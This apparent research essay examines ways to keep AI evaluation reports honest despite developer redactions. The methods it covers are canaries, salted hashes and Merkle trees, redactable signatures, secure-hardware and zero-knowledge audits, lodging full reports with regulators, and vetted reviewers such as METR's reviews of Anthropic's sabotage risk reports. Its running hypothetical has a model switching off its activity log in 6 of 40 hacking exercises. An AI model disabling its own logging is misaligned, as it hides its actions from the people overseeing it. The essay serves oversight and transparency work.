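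Canaries are legally uncertain. A judge could decide that deleting the sentence discloses the demand as much as announcing it would. The government might also ask a court to make the company keep publishing the sentence after it has become false, which would raise serious free speech questions that American courts have not settled. In 2015, Australia banned one kind of canary by making it a crime to disclose whether or not a warrant for a journalist's phone and internet records exists. A missing canary is also ambiguous, because a company may drop the sentence on a lawyer's general advice or forget to renew it.

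An evaluator could publish a canary, a statement such as "no developer has ever blocked one of our reports" that it deletes when it stops being true. A developer could prevent this by contractually banning any conduct that hints at a veto, and could sue the evaluator for breach. If the evaluator had only one engagement under way, the deletion would also identify the developer. A contract clause that openly permits the evaluator to give notice that something was withheld avoids these problems, so a canary makes sense mainly for an evaluator that signed a contract without such a clause.

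### Who would notice a broken promise

Anyone can see when a report has no redaction statement, and anyone who keeps a list of opening notices can see when a promised report never arrived. But if the evaluator falsely states that "nothing was withheld", only its own staff and the developer's are likely to know.

The chance of exposure matters because keeping the promise can hurt the evaluator. Suppose an evaluator that publishes an unwelcome notice has a 30% chance of losing its access to the developer's systems, and a false statement has a 5% chance of being exposed. A self-interested evaluator will then keep its promise only if exposure would hurt it more than six times as much as losing access. If the chance of exposure were also 30%, exposure would only have to hurt more than losing access.

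METR would have a lot to lose if it were caught lying in an assessment, because it depends on donors and other supporters who pay for honest assessments and would have good reason to leave. It can't accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Its funders include the UK AI Security Institute, and it earns a small part of its income advising the European AI Office. But METR also needs developers to give it access. Bak-Coleman argues that the AEF-1 standard cannot address this kind of leverage, and gives the example of an invented evaluator who worries that the company will never hire him or invite him back unless he writes a glowing report.

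An advance commitment doesn't remove that leverage either. The invented evaluator could publish an accurate redaction statement and still describe the results too favorably. But the commitment prevents the evaluator from agreeing to hide that something was withheld, or at least means it would have to lie to do so.

The developer's reputation helps enforce some of the terms. Anthropic has announced that METR will publish its results, so it would have to explain a missing report to journalists, politicians and prospective shareholders. But it would face no such questions about a false statement that nothing was withheld, because outsiders would not know that anything was missing.

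METR's November statement is modest evidence that it keeps its word when doing so is awkward. METR told readers that most of its best evidence was missing while six of its staff were working in Anthropic's offices and on its equipment. However, both sides had agreed to that disclosure, so an omission that the developer wanted to keep secret would be a harder test.

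## Cryptographic commitments to the full report

If an evaluator states that "nothing was withheld", outsiders have no trustworthy original to check the statement against. Even if a court later obtained a draft, the evaluator could have edited it first. A *cryptographic commitment* is a short published code that fixes a document's content without revealing it. If the evaluator publishes this code before the developer sees the draft, it can't later pass off an edited version as the original.

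### From a file to a code

A hash function is a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short code. One common function, SHA-256, always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 digits and letters. The same file always gives the same code, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Anyone can calculate the code from the file, but nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its code or to find two files with the same code.

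In the invented evaluation, the draft includes a paragraph about the model switching off its activity log in 6 of 40 hacking exercises. Before sending the draft to the developer, the evaluator calculates

**C = H(salt, report)**

where H is the hash function and the *salt* is a long random number. It publishes C and keeps the report and the salt private. The developer's lawyers then get the paragraph cut. If a regulator, a court or the public later obtains the original draft and the salt, they can repeat the calculation. If the result is C, they have the text as it stood before the developer's review. If someone has deleted the paragraph from the file, the result will be different.

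Without a salt, readers could guess short findings. If the evaluator hashed only the line "threshold crossed: yes", a reader could hash that line and "threshold crossed: no" and see which one matched. A score out of 40 would take at most 41 guesses. A long report isn't safe either, because the published version contains most of its text. If only one word is missing, a reader can try every word in a dictionary until the hash matches. With a random salt of 128 bits, the reader would have to test each guess with about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible salts.

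*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) gives the standard names for the two properties a commitment C needs. C must be "hiding", meaning it reveals nothing about the document, and "binding", meaning nobody can feasibly open it to two different documents.

The timing of a commitment affects which changes to the report can be detected later. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests giving developers a limited period to point out factual errors, and narrowly defined redaction rights. An evaluator that waits until after this period commits only to the corrected text. If it commits both before and after, anyone who later obtains the two versions can see exactly what changed during the review.

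### Eight findings with two blanks

If the evaluator hashes the whole report at once, it can't prove anything about one paragraph without revealing all the others. A *hash tree*, also called a Merkle tree, lets it reveal and prove each finding separately. The evaluator hashes every finding with its own salt, then hashes the resulting codes in pairs until only one is left.

| Level | Calculation |
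|---|---|
| Eight findings | L1 = H(salt 1, finding 1), and so on to L8 = H(salt 8, finding 8) |
| Four pairs | P1 = H(L1, L2), P2 = H(L3, L4), P3 = H(L5, L6), P4 = H(L7, L8) |
| Two halves | Q1 = H(P1, P2), Q2 = H(P3, P4) |
| Root | R = H(Q1, Q2) |

The evaluator publishes R before the developer reviews the report. Suppose they then agree to withhold finding 3, which describes an unrepaired flaw in office software, and finding 6, which concerns the activity log. The evaluator publishes the other six findings with their salts, but only the codes L3 and L6 for findings 3 and 6.

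A reader hashes the six findings, puts L3 and L6 in the gaps, and does the seven remaining calculations up to the root. If the result is R, the six findings match the committed draft word for word, and two positions are blank. The reader learns nothing about the contents of the blanks. If the evaluator had dropped finding 6 and claimed that there were only seven findings, the reader could not have arrived at R.

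Each finding needs its own salt. If all eight shared one, revealing it with the six published findings would let readers test guesses about the other two. The evaluator should also publish a separate code for each withheld finding. If it withheld findings 3 and 4 and published only P2, readers could still compute R, but they couldn't count the withheld findings.

Readers can also use a tree to check whether a redaction log is complete. If the tree has three blanks but the log has only two entries, an entry is missing. But this check counts positions, which may not correspond to findings. An evaluator could put three findings in one position or add empty positions as padding, and readers couldn't tell until someone opened them.

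### Anthropic's ledger of software flaws

Anthropic already uses commitments on a large scale for security flaws in other people's software, though not for evaluators' findings about its models. Claude searches open-source programs for flaws, and Anthropic keeps the details private while the programs' maintainers fix the flaws. As of November 2, 2026, Anthropic's public ledger listed 7,349 entries, each with a hash of one finding's details (Anthropic, 2026).

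Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists what goes into each hash, including the project, the flaw's location and description, steps to reproduce it, and the severity ratings. The list doesn't include a random salt, though an outsider would have trouble guessing several paragraphs of technical prose exactly. After the disclosure period, Anthropic normally publishes the underlying file, so anyone can hash it and compare the result with the ledger.

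The ledger makes some revisions visible. If an outside security firm changes its severity rating after Anthropic has made the commitment, the finding's page shows the new rating next to the original. An evaluator could use the same format to show that it had downgraded an issue from "significant" to "minor". Entries that Anthropic withdraws also keep their hash and date, so outsiders can still count them.

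Outsiders have used the ledger to check on Anthropic without needing to know what the hidden findings were. Garrity, in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, counted ten findings that were still undisclosed after Anthropic's stated 90-day period. The security company VulnCheck later noticed that the dashboard showed 421 findings as patched, while the ledger showed only 202 as fixed.

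The ledger also shows how much a commitment can leave out. Claude had produced 37,966 candidate findings by November 2, and the ledger covers only those that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Many of the rest may be false alarms or still awaiting review, but if Anthropic left a real flaw out of the ledger, readers would see no sign of the omission. Readers also can't rely on the "date committed" to tell them when Anthropic calculated a hash, because Anthropic states that this date comes from its own records and can be earlier than the calculation.

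### Signatures, timestamps and public logs

A hash shows that a text hasn't changed, and a digital signature also shows who wrote it. The evaluator signs with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Deleting even one word invalidates an ordinary signature, so readers couldn't use the original signature to check what remained of a redacted report, and the evaluator would have to sign it again.

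In *Content Extraction Signatures* (2002), Steinfeld, Bull and Zheng developed signatures that remain valid for extracts of a document. Cryptographers now usually call them redactable signatures. *A General Framework for Redactable Signatures and New Constructions*, by Derler, Pöhls and colleagues, defines them as signatures that remain valid after anyone removes parts of the signed message. In a simple version, the evaluator signs the root of the hash tree. The developer can then black out findings 3 and 6 without the evaluator's help, and readers can confirm that the evaluator wrote the other six.

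It is safer for the evaluator to make each finding and its caveats a single removable unit. If each sentence is a separate unit, the developer can delete "This test was too easy" and keep the reassuring score before it under a valid signature. The evaluator also needs a scheme that shows where units were removed, because some redactable signatures deliberately hide the original length and the positions of the cuts. That suits a hospital that doesn't want to reveal that a patient's file once had another page, but it would keep readers of an evaluation report from detecting omissions.

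A trusted timestamp supplies the date. The evaluator sends C to an independent timestamping service, which adds the time and signs them together without seeing the report. This would solve the problem with the dates in Anthropic's ledger, but an evaluator could still get timestamps for a harsh draft and a mild one, and later open only the mild one.

An append-only public log makes that trick visible, as long as the evaluator has to post every commitment there. The operator can add new entries, but nobody can remove or alter old ones unnoticed. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, which records the certificates browsers use to check that a website is genuine. As *Right to History* (2026) explains, the log is itself a hash tree, so the operator can prove that an entry is in the log and that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's. These proofs are small, about 3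 kilobytes for a log of 80 million events.

Somebody still has to monitor the log, because a dishonest operator could show one version to the evaluator and another to everyone else, and people would notice only if they compared copies. An evaluator could also post its second draft under another name. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) similarly argues that signatures in Sigstore, a system for signing software, become useful in practice only when people know whose keys they are and can monitor a public record.

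A log can also leak information through its timing, just as a public notice that an evaluation has begun can. An evaluator could avoid this by posting one code every Friday. In quiet weeks it would commit to the sentence "nothing to commit this week". Because of the salt, outsiders couldn't distinguish the resulting code from one for a full report.

### Proposals for AI audits

Some AI evaluation tools don't yet give their reports basic protection against editing. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026), which describes a common format for testing AI agents, acknowledges that its reports are unsigned files that anyone handling them could edit. Hashes and signatures are planned. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks evaluators to state whether they used commitments, such as hashes of unpublished test plans, and what restricted publication.

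More ambitious proposals try to prevent any editing of results. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) run the test inside a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that even the machine's owner can't normally read or alter. The developer loads its encrypted model and the auditor loads its encrypted questions, so neither sees the other's material. The secure hardware runs the test, signs the score together with hashes of the model and the test, and sends the signed record to a public log.

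Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks on a compressed version of Llama 3.1, a fairly small model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). It processed 1.84 tokens, or word fragments, per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics processor. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12. They expect that secure graphics processors could reduce the overhead to about fivefold.

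This design has two limitations as a safeguard against omissions. The test produces one overall score, so it cannot record an unexpected observation, such as the model switching off its log. The security analysis also excludes attacks that block communication. If a developer controlled the machine and cut its connection before the score reached the log, the public would see nothing.

Other proposals rely on mathematics instead of secure hardware. A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) used such proofs to show that a private model had produced the outputs behind a benchmark score. The main obstacle has been the amount of computation required. In tests reported in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic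 Proofs of Inference* (2026), an established system called zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters. The faster method proposed in that paper took 5.8 milliseconds to commit to a run, but it depends on assumptions about how neural networks behave, whereas zkLLM relies on cryptographic assumptions.

Larger models became feasible to prove in November 2026. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved all 64 layers of a 32-billion-parameter model on a single graphics processor. Solberg also describes Anthropic's FlashProve system, which handled a 400.7-billion-parameter model while hiding its weights, the numbers learned in training. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) checks random samples of the computation instead of all of it, so that companies can keep running their models as usual.

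| System | Example of reported cost or speed | Gap in the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Sable (Solberg) | 92.5 seconds and 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens, with a proof of about 135 MiB | About 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model's weights |
| FlashProve (Solberg) | About 111 tokens per second, with a proof of about 19 MB per request | By default, each proof checks only one generated token |
| FlashProve-Next (Song) | 450 seconds for one proof on a model with 0.6 billion parameters | By default, almost half of the computation can be wrong |

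If the 40 hacking exercises used four million tokens in total and the evaluator could prove them in pieces of 4,096, the proofs would cost about $62 at Sable's rates and take 25 hours on one processor. A real evaluation would cost more, because agents' transcripts can be much longer than the longest text Solberg tested (16,384 tokens), and the leading models are probably much larger. Even so, cost no longer looks like the decisive objection.

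A bigger problem is that Sable proves the behaviour of a simplified version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic. The simplified and original versions gave the same next token the highest probability 86.3% of the time. An evaluator would therefore have to test the simplified version, or accept that the proof covers a slightly different model from the one tested.

Provable inference addresses kinds of cheating other than omission. It could catch a developer that gave the evaluator a tamer model than the one it sells, or an evaluator that invented a transcript. Here too, the order of events matters. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* describes a process in which the developer sees the audit data before committing to its model, which would give it time to tune the model to the test.

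But if the evaluator ran 60 exercises and published 40, all 40 proofs would still be valid. *MemStrata* (2026), a study of AI memory systems that published hashes of its own tests, acknowledges that the hashes do not stop a dishonest reporter from "selecting favorable outcomes outside the harness" (the official testing software). A proof of a single transcript can also miss a cut. According to Solberg, FlashProve accepts a truncated reply as a valid shorter one, so someone could remove a worrying last paragraph without detection.

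### Before the commitment and after it

An opened commitment proves that a text existed when the evaluator published the code and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the text was complete or honest. If the evaluator agrees during a friendly call in the third week to leave out the six runs, then commits to its draft in the eighth, a regulator who opens the commitment will find that the draft matches the published report. The same is true if the evaluator softens a conclusion before committing.

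Committing earlier makes missing results easier to detect. The evaluator's computers could hash the transcripts automatically each evening and post the root to a public log. Someone who later obtained the transcripts could find the six runs, even if no draft had mentioned them. This works less well for softening, because a transcript shows what the model did but not how serious the researchers thought it was. To make softening detectable, the researchers would also have to write down their first assessments and commit to them.

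Most importantly, a commitment exposes nothing by itself. In the hypothetical case, the public has a 64-character code that reveals nothing about the missing paragraph. The evaluator can decline to release the original draft and its salt, and its contract with the developer may forbid their release. The code becomes useful only if someone with the power to demand the original does so, or if an employee leaks the draft with its salt, which would let anyone confirm that the leak is genuine.

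Even a legal demand can fail if the evaluator has the only copy of the report and the salt. The evaluator could delete the salt and claim to have lost it, and C would then be impossible to open. Someone outside both organisations therefore needs to hold a second copy.

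## Lodging the unredacted report with a regulator

*Lodging* means depositing the complete report with a public authority that keeps it confidential. The authority can then compare it with the published text, which nobody can do with a hash alone. The FDA's files made this comparison possible for antidepressant trials, but outside researchers, not the FDA, showed how journals had presented failed trials as successes. An authority that receives AI reports therefore needs a duty to compare the versions and permission to publish the result.

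### The route of one report

In the hypothetical evaluation, a model switched off its activity log in 6 of 40 hacking exercises, and the developer's lawyers had the paragraph about this cut from the report. A law could have required the evaluator to lodge the unredacted report with a regulator.

The evaluator should file the report itself. If the developer filed it, it could submit the version its lawyers had approved for publication, and the regulator would find no omissions when comparing it with the public report. The law would also have to override the evaluator's nondisclosure agreement, which probably forbids sharing the draft with anyone but the developer.

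The evaluator would lodge two versions with the regulator, the first draft on the day the developer receives it, before anyone there has commented, and the final text after corrections but before redactions. The regulator could find every redaction by comparing the final text with the published report. It could compare the draft with the final text to find changes made during the developer's review, such as "serious" becoming "notable". The evaluator would also send its redaction log and a short list of reasons for any change to a finding. If it had published a hash of the draft, it would send the salt too.

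An official would run a text comparison, check the differences against the log and the list of reasons, and publish one of three fixed statements:

- The published report is complete.
- The published report differs from the lodged versions only in ways the evaluator has recorded.
- The published report differs in ways the evaluator has not recorded.

The third statement would show that the paragraph was cut without revealing what it said. The regulator should publish a statement for every report, even when nothing is wrong, just as an evaluator should with its redaction statements.

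The law must clearly permit these statements. The Trade Secrets Act, for example, makes it a crime for US government employees to disclose business secrets without legal authority. Saying that two documents differ probably reveals no secret, but an official who risks prosecution may prefer to say nothing.

### Illinois, California and New York

None of the three state AI laws sets up this process. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) comes closest, because it covers a report by an outside auditor who checks compliance each year. But the developer files the report, and sends only the redacted version to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general within 30 days of receiving it. The developer keeps the full version for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

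The two authorities can also request access to the report, but only "with redactions", on the same grounds that apply to the public copy. A request therefore seems to give them nothing new. Lawyers at DLA Piper found no provision that gives any state body an explicit right to the unredacted report.

The Illinois act's only other mention of unredacted reports exempts them from public-records requests when the agency or the attorney general holds them, so legislators apparently expected that the state might sometimes obtain one. A developer could hand it over voluntarily, or the attorney general could seek it in a lawsuit. The attorney general can sue over a false statement or a document that doesn't comply with the act, but it is hard to show that a redaction was improper without seeing what was redacted.

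The auditor may not have a full record either. The developer must show the auditor all the unredacted material, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the developer can restrict note-taking and copying and require the auditor to work on site.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. The developer writes the summary and does not have to attach an outside evaluator's report. It must keep whatever it redacts from its published documents, but the law does not expressly give any state body the right to see that material.

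New York briefly had a stronger rule in the first version of the RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025. According to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), the attorney general could ask to see a developer's safety protocol "with redactions only to the extent required by federal law". A developer also had to keep its test results in enough detail for others to repeat the tests. The act banned knowingly false or materially misleading statements "or omissions" in the documents it required.

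All three provisions disappeared before the act took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the replacement, which the governor signed in March 2026. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the state wanted to align its law with California's. The replacement gives oversight to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Developers must send that office summaries of internal risk assessments and keep redacted information for five years. The replacement bans materially false or misleading statements but no longer mentions omissions. A lawyer could argue that an omission makes a report misleading, but the old wording would have made that argument much easier.

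However, New York's office could partly make up for this through its rulemaking power. The replacement text, as introduced in the New York State Assembly (2026), lets the office write rules to implement the act and consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. The office might be able, without a new law, to use this power to require developers to lodge evaluators' reports. Its authority to impose duties on evaluators would be less certain, because the act regulates developers.

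### What the EU AI Office can demand

The EU's AI Office has the strongest rights of access. A developer that signs the code of practice must give the office its model report, unredacted except where national security law requires redactions, by the time it puts the model on the market. The developer must also keep detailed records of its evaluations for at least ten years after release.

The code is weaker on outside evaluators' own reports because it makes an exception for confidentiality obligations. The developer usually drafts the confidentiality agreement, so it could make the evaluator's report confidential and then cite the agreement as its reason for omitting it. The developer would still have to cover the important results in its model report, but in its own words.

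The AI Act provides another route, which also covers developers that haven't signed the code. Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documentation that the act requires and any other information it needs to check compliance. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses or supplies incomplete or misleading information. Under Article 92, it can also evaluate a model itself and appoint independent experts to help. But both powers are directed at the developer. An outside evaluator has no general duty to send the AI Office its drafts, so the office would first have to suspect that a draft contained something worth requesting.

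| | What the authority receives routinely | What the developer must keep | Right to the unredacted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Illinois** | Redacted audit report; summaries of internal risk assessments | Full audit report, while a frontier model is deployed plus five years | None stated |
| **California** | Summaries of internal risk assessments | Information redacted from published documents, for five years | None stated |
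| **New York** | Summaries of internal risk assessments | Information redacted from published documents, for five years | None stated, though the new office can add reporting rules |
| **European Union** | Model report, from developers that signed the code | Evaluation records, for at least ten years after release | Signatories must submit the model report unredacted; the Commission can demand more |

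None of these laws requires the authority to tell the public when a published version leaves out something important. Even in Brussels, an official who noticed that the public summary omitted a worrying result from the full model report would have no duty to disclose the omission.

Three proposals in the US Congress could increase federal access to findings. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that would set up evaluations and could block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see results before anyone edits them. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so the regulator could refuse to decide until it had seen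 the complete evaluation. If a private evaluator wrote its report after the release, though, the regulator would no longer have that leverage and would need an explicit right to the report.

### Redacted contracts at the SEC

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has tried both reviewing redactions in advance and letting companies redact first. Listed companies must publish their important contracts, such as drug licences and supply deals, with their SEC filings, but can black out sensitive terms such as prices. Before 2019, a company that wanted to do this had to lodge the full contract with SEC staff, along with an application that justified the redactions and proposed how long they should last. If the staff weren't persuaded, the company had to publish more of the contract.

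Since April 2019, companies have been able to redact most such contracts without applying. They must state on the first page that they have left terms out and mark each omission with brackets. SEC staff check a selection of these contracts and can ask for the full text and the company's reasons for the redactions. The SEC made the change to save companies time and money, and did not intend to let them hide more.

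Research on the older system suggests that advance review did not stop companies from using redactions to hide bad news. In *Do Firms Redact Information from Material Contracts to Conceal Bad News?* (2022), Dichu Bao, Yongtae Kim and Lixin Su compared companies' requests to redact with the amount of short selling (betting that a share price will fall) that public information couldn't explain, which they treated as a sign that managers privately knew of bad news. Companies with more of this unexplained short selling were more likely to request redactions. The link was stronger where outside monitoring was weaker, and companies with both redactions and heavy unexplained short selling tended to perform worse later.

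This is only indirect evidence of concealment, because a struggling company might sign unusual contracts that contain more genuine secrets, and short sellers might be reacting to the same troubles. But the SEC's staff had the full contracts and could compare them with the public versions, so the study gives reason to doubt that a regulator with the original will notice every misleading cut. The staff were reading contracts one at a time and may not have known about the company's other problems.

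Investors seem to react to visible redactions. Robert Verrecchia and Joseph Weber found in *Redacted Disclosure* (2006) that shares in companies that redacted contracts cost more to trade, as economists expect when some investors fear that others know more. Audra Boone, Ioannis Floros and Shane Johnson (2016) studied companies selling shares to the public for the first time. Nearly 40% had redacted something, and these companies tended to price their shares further below what investors would pay on the first day of trading. Redaction therefore seems to cost companies money even when a regulator has approved it.

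Researchers would find it hard to show whether redactions became less justified after 2019. Counting them wouldn't be enough, because the new rule also made legitimate redactions easier. A company that once published a mildly sensitive price to avoid the paperwork might now black it out. Researchers would need to see the redacted text to judge whether each redaction was justified, and the SEC no longer routinely collects the full contracts. An AI regulator would face a similar problem if it accepted redacted reports for a few years and then wanted to know whether developers had redacted more than they should have.

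The state AI laws are closer to the SEC's current system than to its old one, but they are weaker in two ways. SEC staff can ask for the full contract, while Illinois has no clear right to the full audit report. The SEC also allows companies to redact terms without applying only if those terms are not material to investors, and the three states have no such limit. A developer in Illinois could redact a trade secret from the audit report even if the secret was the main evidence that the developer had broken the law.

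### Incentives to write less

Evaluators might respond to a lodging rule by putting less in writing. The law firm Cooley warns developers that Illinois's audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. It advises them to review their documentation practices and the role of legal privilege, which protects confidential communications with lawyers. If a draft goes straight to a regulator, the developer may ask the evaluator to raise problems by phone before writing anything. The developer could also hire the evaluator through its lawyers and claim that the report is privileged.

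American air accident investigations offer a partial solution. Lawyers in a damages suit can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence, so the Board is less likely to write them with a future trial in mind. A lodging law could similarly bar people from using an evaluator's first draft against the developer in such a suit. It should still let the regulator use the draft to show that the published report left something out.

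The law could also specify which records the evaluator must lodge, such as its test plan and an automatically generated list of every test it ran. The evaluator could still keep its interpretation out of the first draft, but it couldn't easily hide that the six runs took place. Like early cryptographic commitments, this requirement would help less against softened conclusions.

### Public-records requests and political pressure

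A journalist or rival company could ask the regulator for the full report under a public-records law. Illinois exempts the unredacted audit report and the auditor's working papers. California and New York exempt incident reports and assessments of internal risk, but their AI laws don't exempt an outside evaluator's full report because they don't require anyone to submit one. General trade-secret protections might cover parts of it. Any lodging law should include its own exemption, or developers will reasonably fear that the reports they file will eventually become public.

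A complete exemption would prevent outsiders from challenging, as Robert Vaughn did, the government's reason for withholding each part. The regulator's statement on whether the versions match would then be the only thing the public could learn about the lodged report, so the exemption should not cover that statement.

Politicians who favour a developer could push the regulator to delay an embarrassing statement, and those who dislike one could push it to leak a finding. The fixed wording and a deadline would help by leaving the regulator less room to exaggerate or stall. Giving copies to two authorities that don't answer to the same person would also help. In Illinois and New York, voters elect the attorney general separately from the governor, who controls the agency responsible for AI.

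Copies in several states would be even harder to suppress, though each extra copy could also be stolen. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states share confidential AI safety reports securely through a platform that financial regulators already have.

### Sealed copies and descriptions

Hackers could realistically steal an unredacted report from a regulator. In 2016, hackers broke into the SEC's filing system and stole company results before publication, and traders used them to make more than $4 million. In 2020, hackers stole documents about COVID-19 vaccines from the European Medicines Agency. Some later appeared online, and the agency said the perpetrators had altered some of them in ways that could undermine trust in vaccines. A published hash would let an evaluator show that a leaked report had been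 altered, but it couldn't undo the release of genuine instructions for a cyberattack.

The regulator rarely needs the instructions, though. In the invented evaluation, only the page on exploiting the office software is dangerous. The paragraph about the activity log would be of little use to an attacker, so the evaluator could lodge it in full and treat the other page differently.

One option is for the evaluator to give the regulator an encrypted copy of that page and split the key into three shares, held by the evaluator, the regulator and a court. Any two shares can open the file, but one alone can't. A thief who broke into the regulator's computers therefore couldn't read the file, and if the evaluator later claimed to have lost its share, the regulator and the court could still open it. The developer holds no share, so it can't stop them.

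The regulator can't tell whether a sealed file contains the missing page or gibberish until somebody opens it. It could check files at random. If it opened one in ten, an evaluator that had filed five fakes would have about a 41% chance of being caught. The regulator could open more files from evaluators with a poor record, but its staff would then see more of the dangerous material.

Another option is to lodge a description, such as "one page of steps for exploiting a flaw in common office software", and a salted hash of the page. The evaluator keeps the page in a secure room, where an official can read it and check it against the hash. This creates no new copy to steal, but it fails if the evaluator destroys the page. The regulator could then prove only that the evaluator could not produce the right document, so the law would need to punish the loss itself. This option suits material so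 dangerous that even an encrypted copy seems too risky, but a sealed copy is safer when the regulator doubts the evaluator.

### Staff and expertise

Regulators still have much hiring to do, as New York shows. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported in September that the state's AI oversight office had just appointed its first full-time employee, a little over three months before the RAISE Act was due to take effect. On November 17, the attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). New York and Illinois can also charge large developers for the cost of running their AI laws, so a small budget need not be permanent.

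Comparing reports would take less work than evaluating models. If six developers each had five outside evaluations a year, and an official needed two days to compare the versions of each report and check the log, the work would take 60 days, or roughly a quarter of one person's working year. Software could do much of the comparison, and the official wouldn't need to understand a hacking exercise to see that a paragraph about it was missing.

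The official would need technical expertise to judge whether the missing paragraph mattered, or whether the evaluator had a good reason for changing "serious" to "notable". Latham & Watkins expect few qualified auditors in Illinois at first, because financial auditors often know little about AI safety and AI safety researchers often have no formal audit experience. Regulators will recruit from the same pool, and developers can usually pay more.

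## Review of redacted findings by vetted experts

An official who compares two versions of a report can see that a paragraph is missing, but not whether it mattered. A *vetted reviewer* can judge whether it did. This outside expert is cleared to read the withheld material and to say publicly whether withholding it was justified.

The reviewer signs a confidentiality agreement, compares the complete report with the published version, and checks each cut against the reason given for it. The reviewer then publishes a verdict without revealing the missing text. In the hypothetical evaluation with 40 hacking exercises, the developer cited security as its reason for cutting three sentences about the activity log. A reviewer might write that security justified removing one of them, but that the other two cast doubt on the report's conclusion and could safely be published. The evaluator could write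 the same in a redaction log but, unlike the reviewer, it is a party to the dispute.

The best-documented AI examples are METR's reviews of reports that Anthropic wrote about its own models. An evaluator's report would need a reviewer from a third organisation. METR could describe what Anthropic removed from METR's November assessment, but it could hardly judge those cuts neutrally. When Liam Byrne's House of Commons committee asked about the cuts, Anthropic declined to provide the evidence. A reviewer trusted by both Anthropic and the committee could have read it and told the committee whether Anthropic's commercial and safety reasons applied to everything removed.

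### Four questions about each cut

In 2025 Anthropic asked METR to judge its redactions by four criteria. The same four now appear in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks:

1. **Scope.** What kind of material did the developer remove, and how much?
2. **Justification.** Does the reviewer agree with the reasons the developer has given in public?
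3. **Balance.** Do the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the developer's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency?
4. **Materiality.** Do any of the redactions bear on the reviewer's substantive disagreements with the report?

A redaction can pass the second test but fail the third. For example, a developer may truthfully call a figure a trade secret even though the figure is old, rivals could roughly guess it, and the safety argument depends on it.

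The fourth question is too narrow because it covers only disagreements. Suppose the reviewer agrees that a model is safe, mainly because of a redacted test result. The redaction doesn't bear on any disagreement, so it isn't material under the policy's wording, but readers of the public version can't see the main reason to believe the conclusion. A better question would be whether the reviewer's opinion on any important claim, favourable or not, depends on redacted text.

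### October 2025 and March 2026

METR first applied the criteria to Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR described the redactions as relatively small. They covered how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how its models differ from one generation to the next, and the status of some internal research. Anthropic said it removed the text to prevent misuse and protect commercially sensitive information, and METR agreed that the removed text fitted these reasons. METR also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every cut where it occurred, so readers could be confident that the rest was intact.

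METR did consider some redactions material, although the redacted information supported a point on which it agreed with Anthropic. Part of the case for safety was that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic had removed its estimate of how much more "effective compute" (a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms) had gone into Opus 4. METR recommended a public summary. In the final version, Anthropic disclosed that it had shared such an estimate with METR, along with some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR thought Anthropic was right to keep the estimate itself private.

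Readers could learn from the summary what kind of evidence they were missing and who had seen it. But METR couldn't verify the estimate directly and could do little to test Anthropic's other private answers. It got permission to interview employees who hadn't seen what the company had told METR, and had spoken to one by the time it published. That employee's account had no substantial inconsistencies with Anthropic's. A reviewer can therefore confirm that a redacted passage contains what the developer says it does without knowing whether the passage is true.

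The next review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), concerned a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, and covered five redactions. Anthropic had labelled four as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR generally accepted the labels but corrected two details. One of the four "intellectual property" passages contained no intellectual property, though METR agreed that it was commercially sensitive. The public safety label should have read "public safety and operational security".

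These corrections matter because "commercially sensitive" covers far more than intellectual property, including facts that would merely put off customers. Readers learn from "operational security" that the company is also protecting its own defences.

METR thought that publishing any of the five passages in full would have some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk. It added that Anthropic could release some information from one of them with little downside. METR didn't say which one, so readers can't tell whether Anthropic followed the advice. The policy doesn't require the company to restore a passage when a reviewer objects. If a reviewer numbered the cuts and gave a verdict on each, the public could at least see which objections the developer had ignored.

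### Evidence that never reached the report

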